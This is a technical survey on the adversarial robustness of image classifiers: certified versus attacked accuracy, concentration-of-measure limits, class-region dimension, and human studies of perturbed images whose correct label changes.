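The highest proved robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at k = 8 in the 2026 contest benchmark is 35.49%, far below the 59% to 62% measured with PGD. Undiscovered adversarial examples explain at most part of this gap, because the figures come from different networks. The networks built for easy proofs classify only about 57% of unaltered images correctly, so they would score below 60% even if they were perfectly robust. Bosman and colleagues note that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks,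 so the published score for a large model usually comes from attacks alone.

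## Why no useful classifier can pass at every image

Robust accuracy is measured on a chosen set of test images. Researchers can't require local robustness at every possible image, because only a classifier that gives every image the same label would meet that requirement. The proof uses little more than the definition of a k-mutated image.

### A chain between any two images

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck, both the same size. We can turn the cat picture into the truck picture in small steps. Each step moves every pixel value 8 levels towards its value in the truck picture, or all the way if fewer than 8 levels remain. No pixel value has more than 255 levels to go, and 32 × 8 = 256, so this takes at most 32 steps. Each picture after the first is an 8-mutated image of the one before.

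The label is "cat" at the start and "truck" at the end, so it has to change between two neighbouring pictures in the chain. Those two pictures are 8-adversarial examples for each other. This is true of any classifier that uses at least two labels. A smaller k only makes the chain longer, up to 255 steps for k = 1, so every such classifier has 1-adversarial examples too. Even a classifier that labels every image correctly has adversarial examples, because the correct label also has to change somewhere between the cat and the truck.

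A binary search finds such a pair in a 32-step chain with five runs of the classifier. Each run labels the middle picture of the remaining chain, and the search continues in a half whose two ends have different labels. The pair may not matter, though, because a picture partway along the chain is a mixture of cat and truck, and neither label is clearly right.

Local robustness therefore makes sense only as a requirement for chosen images. Even then, two locally robust images with different labels must differ by more than twice the limit, as Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. If two such images were only 16 levels apart with k = 8, the image halfway between them, rounded to whole levels, would be an 8-mutated image of both, so it would need both labels at once.

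The reverse also holds for any finite collection of images. If every two images with different labels are more than 2k apart, a classifier can be locally robust at all of them by giving each new image the label of the nearest one in the collection. A k-mutated image of a cat photograph is at most k levels from that photograph and more than k levels from every photograph with another label, so the rule still labels it a cat. In Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits without the 1s, the closest pair from different classes was 0.76 apart, so the argument leaves perfect robustness possible on those digits at any ε below 0.38. The nearest-image rule might still mislabel new digits.

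### An "uncertain" output between the classes

Leino and colleagues propose a requirement that a useful classifier can meet at every image. They add an extra output, ⊥, which can be read as "uncertain". A classifier is globally robust at k if, whenever two images are within distance k of each other, they get the same label or at least one of them gets "uncertain".

With k = 8, a classifier of uniformly grey images could answer "dark" for levels up to 123, "uncertain" for 124 to 131 and "bright" from 132 up. Changing the level by 8 can't change the answer from "dark" to "bright", because 123 and 132 are 9 levels apart.

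To detect when an image is close to a boundary, Leino and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's score can change. If the constant is K, moving the image by a distance r changes the score by at most K × r. Suppose a network scores an image 9 for cat, 6 for dog and 2 for truck, and K is 1 for each score. Within distance 1, cat can't fall below 8 and dog can't rise above 7, so the network can output "cat". Within distance 2, cat could fall to 7 while dog rises to 8, so the network outputs "uncertain".

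If the network runs this check at distance k/2 around every image, it is globally robust at k, since two images that both pass with different labels must be more than k apart. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show that the safe L-infinity distance is the top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by 2K. In the example, that is 3/2 = 1.5. They stress that such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

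It is hard to find a small enough K. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives an upper limit, but for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network this was more than ten million, which would make almost every image "uncertain". Leino and colleagues therefore included the extra output in training and never counted it as a correct answer, which pushed the network towards larger leads and brought K down to about 16. The network labelled 77.0% of the test images correctly, and 58.4% both correctly and with a guarantee at a Euclidean distance of 36 levels. The earlier methods they compared it with guaranteed correct labels for at most 51.3%, apart from one whose guarantees hold only with high probability.

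That guarantee doesn't cover even k = 1. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by one level moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 55 levels, which is more than 36. Leino and colleagues say that the L-infinity version of their layer-by-layer limit is loose. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) also points out that the way Leino and colleagues compute the limits is not guaranteed to be sound, and instead computes sound limits after training.

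Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that an attacker could still spoil a classifier's performance by changing images so that it answers "uncertain". The chain argument applies here too, because some images labelled "cat" must lie next to images labelled "uncertain". A classifier that answers "uncertain" to every image is globally robust, but it is useless. An "uncertain" output is worth adding when a refusal does little harm, for instance when a person can look at the image instead.

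### How many images must lie near a boundary?

The chain argument shows that some images have adversarial examples, but not how many. Depending on the shape of the decision boundary, only a few ambiguous images might have them, or nearly all images might.

Two classifiers label random images of CIFAR-10 size, in which every pixel value is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 255. One labels an image "bright" if its first pixel value is at least 128. The other labels it "bright" if the average of all 3,072 values is above 127.5. Both label about half of the images bright.

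With the first classifier, an image has an 8-adversarial example only if its first value is between 120 and 135, which is true of 16 in 256 images, or 6.25%. With the second, nearly every image has one, because the average of so many random values has a standard deviation of only 1.33 levels. Brightening or darkening the whole picture by 8 levels moves the average by about 7.9 levels, or nearly six standard deviations (the shift is slightly less than 8 because some values are already near 0 or 255). Fewer than one image in 100 million is too far from the boundary for this shift to change its label.

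The second classifier shows an effect called concentration of measure. In a space with many dimensions, almost every point can be much closer to a region that holds half of the space than two random points usually are to each other. For some distances, such as Euclidean distance or the number of values changed, this is true of every region that holds half of the space. The one-pixel classifier shows that it isn't true of every such region for L-infinity distance.

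### A theorem about random bits

Diochnos and colleagues used this effect to prove a limit on robustness for inputs made of n random bits, where distance is the number of flipped bits. They used the error-region criterion, so the attacker must reach an input that the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits can raise the error to 50% for large n. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips.

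The figure comes from counting the ones in a string of 10,000 random bits. The average is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, and about 1% of strings have 5,117 or more. Suppose the classifier is wrong on exactly those strings. Half of all strings have at least 5,000 ones, and each of these can be turned into a misclassified string with at most 117 flips. By a theorem from the 1960s, no other set of strings of the same size is harder to reach. The limit therefore holds for every classifier and every rule for the correct label, as long as the classifier is wrong 1% of the time.

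About 234 flips raise the error to 99%. As n grows, the attacker needs more flips but a smaller share of the bits. With a million bits, 1,170 flips are enough, or about 0.12% of the bits. The constant 1.17 applies when n is large, and direct calculations for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits agree with it. Diochnos and colleagues prove a slightly weaker limit of 1.52√n that holds for every n. The theorem does not help an attacker against a classifier that makes no mistakes, such as the true conjunction in the earlier example.

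Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the argument to any concentrated space. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than distance b from a region containing at least half of all inputs. If the classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs are within b of an error.

Suppose at least half of the inputs were further than b from every error. Then all but a share α(b) of the inputs would lie within b of that half. Since the errors make up more than α(b), at least one of them would lie within b of that half, which contradicts the supposition. So more than half of the inputs must lie within b of an error. Applying the same property again shows that an attacker allowed a larger change can reach an error from nearly all inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues also derive limits for the prediction-change criterion, which needs no initial errors.

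### What carries over to L-infinity distance

Shafahi and colleagues used the corrupted-instance criterion to prove a similar theorem for images with real pixel values from 0 to 1. It applies to any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. If images of that class are uniformly random, at least 99.97% of them are either already misclassified or within a Euclidean distance of 1 (255 levels) of an image that the classifier labels differently. That distance is small for CIFAR-10 images, since two random ones are usually more than 22 apart.

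The same formula applies to L-infinity distance, where a distance of 1 permits every image. At 8 levels the formula gives a negative probability, so it guarantees nothing. A sharper version of the inequality guarantees that a region holding half of all images grows to at least 53.1% when expanded to include every image within 8 levels of it. The one-pixel classifier's "dark" half grows from 50% to almost exactly that minimum, so no proof that covers every possible boundary could guarantee much more.

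The guarantee is stronger for small classes. If a label covers a thousandth of all possible images, the same inequality implies that at least 23% of the images with that label are within 8 levels of an image with a different label. This could matter for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, only if its photographs were spread evenly over all possible images.

### Why photographs are different

Uniformly random images look like static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so photographs occupy a tiny and very uneven part of the space. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues includes a factor for this, equal to the highest density that a class reaches anywhere. The factor is 1 for uniformly random images, but for a class packed into a small region it can be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. Diochnos and colleagues say that their limits don't cover the distributions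 that produce images or voices.

Classifiers for images with more pixels aren't necessarily easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues prove that enlarging MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels doesn't change the best possible robustness, once one allows for the larger image, even if it has many times more dimensions. They also compared classifiers for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values, with classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to attack, with or without training against attacks. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs.

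Concentration can be measured on real images. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), Prescott, Zhang and Evans looked for a region that holds at least 5% of CIFAR-10 images and grows as little as possible when expanded to include everything within a given L-infinity distance. At a distance of 8 levels, they found one that grew from 5.2% of the images to only 6.3%. The best region found by an earlier method, from *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), grew to 18.1%.

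If a classifier's mistakes filled exactly the region that Prescott and colleagues found, the classifier would be wrong on about 5% of unaltered images, and an attacker could raise its error rate only to about 6%. Concentration therefore permits an error-region robustness of nearly 94% at k = 8. The best networks have robust accuracies of only around 70%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of the images is not the main reason classifiers are vulnerable.

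They acknowledge that their classifier may be impossible to learn, since building it requires knowing the correct label of every image. Its mistakes also need not resemble those of a real network. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also requires the mistakes to fall on images whose labels are about as uncertain as the labels of images that leading classifiers get wrong. This requirement lowered the estimated limit in every setting tested. Still, neither result shows that photographs make adversarial examples unavoidable at k = 8, so it makes sense to look for a cause in the networks.

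### Random convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proved that such networks have adversarial examples when their weights are random. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that these examples exist even closer to the original image, at essentially the smallest possible distance, and showed how to find them.

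Their theorem applies to one fixed input, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and a network whose weights are drawn at random in the usual way for starting training. With at least 95% probability, a single step along the gradient changes the predicted label. The Euclidean length of the step stays below a constant however many values the input has. If most of those values are not close to zero, the step is therefore tiny compared with the input, and the ratio of their lengths shrinks like one over the square root of the number of values.

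The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The score, whose sign determines the label, is at most some constant a in size. Its slope at the input is at least some constant C. And the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, so the slope stays at 2C/3 or more. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C then changes the score by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. That is more than a, so the sign flips. (A single straight step takes a little more work to prove.)

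The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers is fixed, and the layers don't widen too much from one to the next.
- The picture is large enough, and its grid of positions wraps around at the edges or has a similar symmetry.
- There are two classes, and success means a change of prediction.
- The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is smooth. This excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold there too.

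The theorem's biggest limitation is that it applies to an untrained network, whose labels mean nothing. Training could in principle remove the weakness. The theorem also uses Euclidean distance. Part of the proof relies on the gradient being spread over many values, none of them large. This suggests that the change is also small in L-infinity distance, but Daniely and Mehalel don't state a bound.

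### The "exponential misalignment" study

The evidence for trained networks comes from measurements by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They took the region of images to which a network gives a certain class with a probability above 90%, and measured how many independent directions the images in that region vary in.

To collect images from the "dog" region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that it saw a dog. They repeated this many times and computed a number called the participation ratio. If the collected images vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is 10. If they vary equally in all 3,072 directions, it is 3,072. (Strictly, every such region of a continuous network has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough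 change in any direction keeps the probability above 90%. The ratio counts the directions in which the images vary substantially.)

One standard CIFAR-10 network labels 94.78% of test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Salvatore and colleagues found that its class regions had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a single class had about 10. They call this gap exponential misalignment because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. Nearly all the images they collected from such regions look like noise to a person.

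They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies at k = 8. The dimension tended to be lower for networks with higher robust accuracy. The "dog" regions of four of these networks show this trend.

| Network, as listed on RobustBench | Robust accuracy | Dimension of the "dog" region |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | about 3,060 |
| Wong2020Fast | 43.21% | 1,397 |
| Wu2020Adversarial_extra | 60.04% | 307 |
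| Peng2023Robust | 71.07% | 133 |

Even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250, averaged over the ten classes. Some of the collected images looked like the right animal, but only in the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks. A second way of estimating dimension gave different numbers but the same trend, as did tests on ImageNet.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that high dimension causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, it fills so much of the space that any picture of a dog must be close to it. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the squared Euclidean distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises from low to full. This supports the trend, but 50 is still too far to explain attacks at k = 8, because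 an 8-mutated image is at a squared distance of at most about 3 from the original. For the real networks, the measured distance fell towards zero.

The method of collecting the images probably explains part of the correlation. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change to the noise makes a fragile network 90% confident of a dog, the collected images are still almost pure noise, so their measured dimension is close to 3,072. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the noise. The measured dimension may therefore be partly another measure of fragility, rather than a separate cause of it.

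The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test images they label correctly. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have low-dimensional class regions. Training a network that way and then attacking it would be a better test of the explanation.

### How many class regions surround an image

A high-dimensional region can pass close to an image in many places. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) estimated how many patches of confidently labelled images surround a given image. Fort looked for a single pattern of pixel changes that, when added to many images, would give each its own randomly chosen label. With a standard ImageNet network and images of 224 by 224 pixels, this worked for about 160 images at once.

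The estimate follows from a simple model. With 1,000 classes, a random pattern that leads to some confident label has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving one image its chosen label. The chance that it does this for 100 images at once is 1 in 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰⁰. There must therefore be roughly 10³⁰⁰ patches around each image for such a pattern to exist. Fort gives the number more loosely, as 10 to a power on the order of 100.

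The estimate comes from a model in which the patches around different images are unrelated, which may not be true of real networks. The pixel changes were also large compared with the usual limit of 8 levels, so most of these patches may lie outside the ball for k = 8. Even if the estimate is far too high, Fort has good reason to doubt any defence based on finding and correcting the patches one by one.

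## When the correct label changes inside the ball

Robust accuracy requires a classifier to give every image in the ball the same label. This is reasonable only if every k-mutated image still shows what the original showed, a premise Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. The premise is hard to doubt at k = 1 but false at k = 255, where the ball contains every image. Between these values, each image has a smallest k at which a permitted change can alter its correct label. This threshold varies from image to image, but a benchmark uses the same k for all of them.

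When the correct label changes inside the ball, a robustness test can count a right answer as an error or a wrong answer as robust. The error-region criterion avoids both mistakes, but it requires someone to judge what each changed image shows, so several research groups have asked people to make such judgments.

### Counterexamples with an acceptable label

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined the counterexamples found by the verifier α,β-CROWN. They called a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label for the changed image. The expert may accept more than one label. In one of their examples, a carelessly written 0 also looks like a 6. The network labels the original as 0 and the changed copy as 6, and both labels are reasonable.

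An expert can't look at thousands of images, so an ensemble of other classifiers labels them instead, with nine classifiers for MNIST digits and 13 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The ensemble accepts any label that at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, give to the image. If no label gets that many votes, the threshold drops until one does.

They tested three networks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The last column is calculated from their counts.

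| Network | ε | Counterexamples | False positives, according to the ensemble | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03 | 695 | 48 | 6.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.05 | 881 | 49 | 5.6% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.03 | 340 | 30 | 8.8% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.05 | 584 | 33 | 5.7% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.03 | 313 | 16 | 5.1% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.05 | 507 | 14 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.03 | 615 | 12 | 1.95% |
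| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.03 | 691 | 18 | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.03 | 925 | 45 | 4.9% |

Afzal and colleagues' headline rates for the two datasets, 6.9% and 1.95%, each cover only one network at one radius. Across all the rows, the rates are 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10, a smaller difference.

They then checked the same two rows by eye. For MNIST, 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors, and 44 of the 647 supposed errors were false positives. That makes 48 − 13 + 44 = 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%. (The paper's figure is 12.86%, but its true-positive rate of 88.63% agrees with 11.4%.) For CIFAR-10, the count is 12 − 4 + 27 = 35 out of 615, or 5.7%. The ensemble had missed more than half of the false positives on each dataset.

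An ε of 0.03 lets each pixel change by less than 8 levels, which is far too little to redraw a digit. Most of the MNIST false positives are therefore probably digits that were already ambiguous before the perturbation, and the mistake is assuming that every image has exactly one correct label.

Afzal and colleagues propose a repair that fits this diagnosis. The ensemble lists the acceptable labels for the original image, and the verifier then searches only for a changed image whose label is not on the list. If the ensemble lists 1 and 7 for a digit, a switch from 7 to 1 no longer counts as an adversarial example, but a switch from 7 to 8 does. Leino and Fredrikson's affinity robustness also allows a set of labels, but it requires a whole group of top-ranked classes to stay the same, while Afzal and colleagues require only that the top label be on the list.

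For the two-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.03, the new search, which excluded acceptable labels, found 682 counterexamples. People judged only 22 of them (3.2%) to be false positives. The number of digits proved robust rose by just 13, from 294 to 307. About 11% of the first counterexamples were false, but around 95% of the digits that had a counterexample also had a genuine one. In this test, false positives therefore had little effect on how robust the network looked.

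The repair would work less well at larger distances, because the list of acceptable labels is based on the original image. If a change turned a clear 3 into a clear 8, the list would still contain only 3, so the correct answer, 8, would count as an error. And if a digit that could be a 1 or a 7 became a clear 7, an answer of 1 would still be accepted.

### Wrong answers that count as robust

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied the opposite mistake in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In an invariance-based adversarial example, the correct label changes but the prediction does not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Their definition limits the distance between the original and changed images and requires the changed image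 to show a recognisable new class, so turning a digit into a smudge doesn't count.

A classifier with this fault is easy to build. For example, a program could turn every pixel darker than half brightness black and every other pixel white, then classify the digit. This reduces accuracy only slightly on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are already close to black or white, and it makes the program very robust because it removes most changes smaller than 0.5. If the missing strokes of a 4 are added to a 1 in grey, at brightness 0.45, a person sees a 4, but the program erases the grey strokes and still classifies the image as a 1. A robustness test doesn't detect this error because the predicted label hasn't changed.

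To produce such images automatically, the researchers took these steps:

1. Take a test digit and choose a target class that it could plausibly turn into. For a 1, the target was always a 4 or a 7.
2. Take training digits of the target class and rotate, shift, shear and resize them slightly. Pick the result that is closest to the test digit.
3. Move every pixel value of the test digit towards that result, by no more than the limit.

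With a limit of 0.3, a black pixel that is white in the target becomes dark grey (0.3), and a white pixel that is black in the target becomes light grey (0.7). The method doesn't use a classifier, so the same images can be used to test any classifier.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often people gave an altered digit a new label in the study by Tramèr and colleagues.

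| Limit | Automatic method | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (76 levels) | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 (102 levels) | 37% | 88% |

A change was supposed to count as a success only if at least 70% of people agreed on the new label. The text of the 2019 paper gives a lower figure for the automatic method at 0.3. There was 70% agreement on a new label for 14 of the 100 digits and on the old label for 74. The 21% figure probably counts whichever answer was most common. These figures are minimums, since a more skilful editor might have changed more labels within the same limits.

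Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the altered images that people had labeled differently from the originals. The table compares the classifiers' answers with their ordinary robust accuracy, which uses the original label. ABS models what each digit looks like, Binary-ABS does the same after converting pixels to black or white, and the last network was trained on images altered by PGD with a limit of 0.3.

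| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| PGD-trained | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The undefended network has the worst robust accuracy and agrees with people most often. The samples are small, though. Only 21 automatic images succeeded at 0.3, so 33% is seven images. In the 2019 results for the same limit, every model, including the undefended one, got all the successful images wrong, except that one model got one right. The evidence that robust models do worse under an L-infinity limit therefore comes from the later paper.

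A mathematically sound proof of robustness can cover many images whose original label is no longer right. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proof that, for 87% of MNIST test digits, it gives every image within a ball of radius 0.4 the original digit's correct label. On 100 automatically generated images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

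### Why more robust models did worse

Suppose the nearest image with a different correct label is 0.3 away from a particular digit. A classifier that labels the digit correctly and keeps that label for every image within 0.4 must get the nearby image wrong, however good its training. If it keeps the label only within 0.2, it can get that image right, but it may mislabel images 0.25 away, where the correct label is still the same.

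One radius could suit every image if the distance measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. L-infinity distance does not, since brightening a whole picture by 100 levels may not change its class, while a smaller change can turn a 3 into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance with this property is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could label every new image correctly by keeping a single example of each class and copying the label of the nearest one.

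The geometry only partly explains why robust networks miss changes in the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against PGD with limits from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less often as the limit rose. On images changed by 0.3 or more, a network trained with a limit of 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended one. A network can be robust at 0.2 without ignoring a change of 0.3, so the insensitivity had spread beyond the distance used in training. Robustness to ordinary attacks doesn't extend past the training limit in the same way. The network trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at that distance but 7% at 0.4.

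Tramèr and colleagues use a simple task to explain how a network can ignore changes this large and still label test digits correctly. The correct label depends only on the sign of one number, x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second number, x₂, is 1 or −1. In general, x₂ has almost nothing to do with the label, but in a cleaned-up dataset its sign matches the label, say, 99% of the time. A classifier that looks only at x₂ is then 99% accurate on that dataset, and no change below 1 can affect its answer. But a change of just over 0.5 flips the sign of x₁ and with it the correct label. The classifier therefore appears to have 99% robust accuracy on the dataset at a distance of 0.99, but an attacker can make it wrong on every input it had labelled correctly.

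MNIST seems to contain clues like x₂. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of pixels brighter than one half, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well and withstands changes of 0.4, though it should have little to do with what makes an 8. Varying such clues during training is one way to stop a network from relying on them. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits before adding the PGD changes, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits on the PGD changes still did worse than the undefended network.

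These results come from limits of 76 and 102 levels, about ten times the usual k = 8 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand such large changes.

### What people see in altered photographs

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested people on CIFAR-10 photographs with a limit of 0.1, or about 25 levels. They used PGD to make two altered versions of each of 100 photographs. After each step, they adjusted one version to look more like the original, according to a standard measure of structural similarity, and the other to look less like it. Ninety-nine people each labelled 25 images of a single kind, choosing from the ten classes.

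| Images | People's accuracy | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 4.45 |
| Altered, kept similar | 79% | 3.98 |
| Altered, made dissimilar | 36% | 3.04 |

Both altered sets obey the same limit of 25 levels, so that limit is a poor predictor of what people will see. The low confidence for the last set suggests that many of those photographs had become hard to recognise rather than turning into clear pictures of something else. Such images may have no correct label.

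The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is k = 8, a third as large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy at this limit, then collected the 2,629 test images altered by AutoAttack that it misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 each labelled all of these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

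By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For about 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. In one example, an altered image of a horse looks like a dog. Most of the other invalid images were too unclear for anyone to label reliably.

If people would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%. A classifier that shared these raters' judgement would be marked wrong on the 727 images that no longer show their original class, so it could score at most 92.7%. To score higher, it would have to give some images a label that people reject. Leaving out those 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, still well below people's.

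The 727 is probably a rough figure. All three raters belonged to the research team. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and the raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some images were probably hard to recognise before the attack. However, the attack was aimed at a network, and one aimed at people might spoil more images within the same limit.

Whether an attack changes the correct label also depends on the network it targets. An ordinary network changes its predicted label after alterations that mean nothing to a person. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and others showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more often. As networks become more robust, a growing share of their remaining "errors" may therefore be images whose correct label has changed or disappeared.

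The premise that the correct label stays the same inside the ball is more reliable for larger photographs. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) changed pixel values in 256-by-256-pixel pictures by 2 to 16 levels to mislead a group of networks. People asked to name what a single altered picture showed made relatively few mistakes, even at 16 levels.

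The changes did influence people more subtly. In one experiment, people saw two altered copies of the same picture side by side, with no time limit. The researchers had pushed one copy towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 levels, people chose the copy pushed towards the label in the question 52% of the time, slightly but reliably more than the 50% expected by chance. A network that had played no part in making the changes did so 85.3% of the time. Asking about trucks instead shifted people's choices the other way, so they weren't just picking the clearer or more distorted copy.

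*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* casts doubt on such agreement. It examined earlier experiments with other kinds of adversarial images and found that people were often making educated guesses from colour and similar clues, helped by the short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance. The side-by-side design addresses some of this criticism. In any case, a 2-point bias between two copies of an omelette picture is no evidence that the correct label changed to cat, because both copies still show an omelette.

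### Distances between classes

If correct labels often changed within 8 levels, one might expect some photographs from different classes to be that close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues looked for such pairs in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They used four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of the ImageNet classes. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distance between two images with different labels, converted to levels.

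| Dataset | Usual limit | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

The closest pair in CIFAR-10 is 54 levels apart, far more than the 16 levels needed to keep two balls of radius 8 from overlapping. By the earlier argument about finite collections of images, some classifier is therefore both correct and locally robust at every image in the dataset. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for whole classes that are far enough apart, and conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on such data.

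The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. In SVHN, for example, one photograph appeared twice with different labels, which would have made the smallest distance zero.

The measurements show that a robust classifier exists for the collected images. They can't show that every ball keeps its correct label, because almost none of the images in a ball are in the dataset. In MNIST, the closest two images with different labels are 188 levels apart, or 0.737 on the 0-to-1 scale, so balls of radius 0.3 around them don't overlap. But people saw a different digit in about a quarter of the images that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand at that limit. Adding one of those images to the dataset with its new label would reduce the smallest distance from 0.737 to 0.3. Adding a single altered horse that everyone took for a dog would lower the CIFAR-10 figure from 54 levels to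 8.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not every possible image, and that real tasks are messier than curated benchmarks. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

Distance between classes also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will do well on new images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to any known image of its own class. A nearest-neighbour classifier would then mislabel it.

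Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between training and test images in a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD-altered images at the usual limit. Under a ten-step PGD attack, it correctly labelled about 93% of the training images but only 43.51% of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 83.51%, compared with 93.81% after ordinary training. They blame current training methods for this loss, because the network's robustness on the training images did not extend to new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised their most robust CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% without reducing its accuracy on unaltered images.

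### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had argued that the loss may be unavoidable, and proved that it is for a task they constructed. Each input has a label y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number in the input, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are mostly noise, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

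When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of these numbers is almost useless for predicting the label. But their average has an expected value of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of only 0.01. The expected value is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker may change every number by up to 0.06. Shifting the 10,000 weak numbers by that much against the label moves their expected average from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. A change of 0.06 can't flip the sign of x₁, which is 1 or −1.

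| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sign of x₁ | 95% | 95% |

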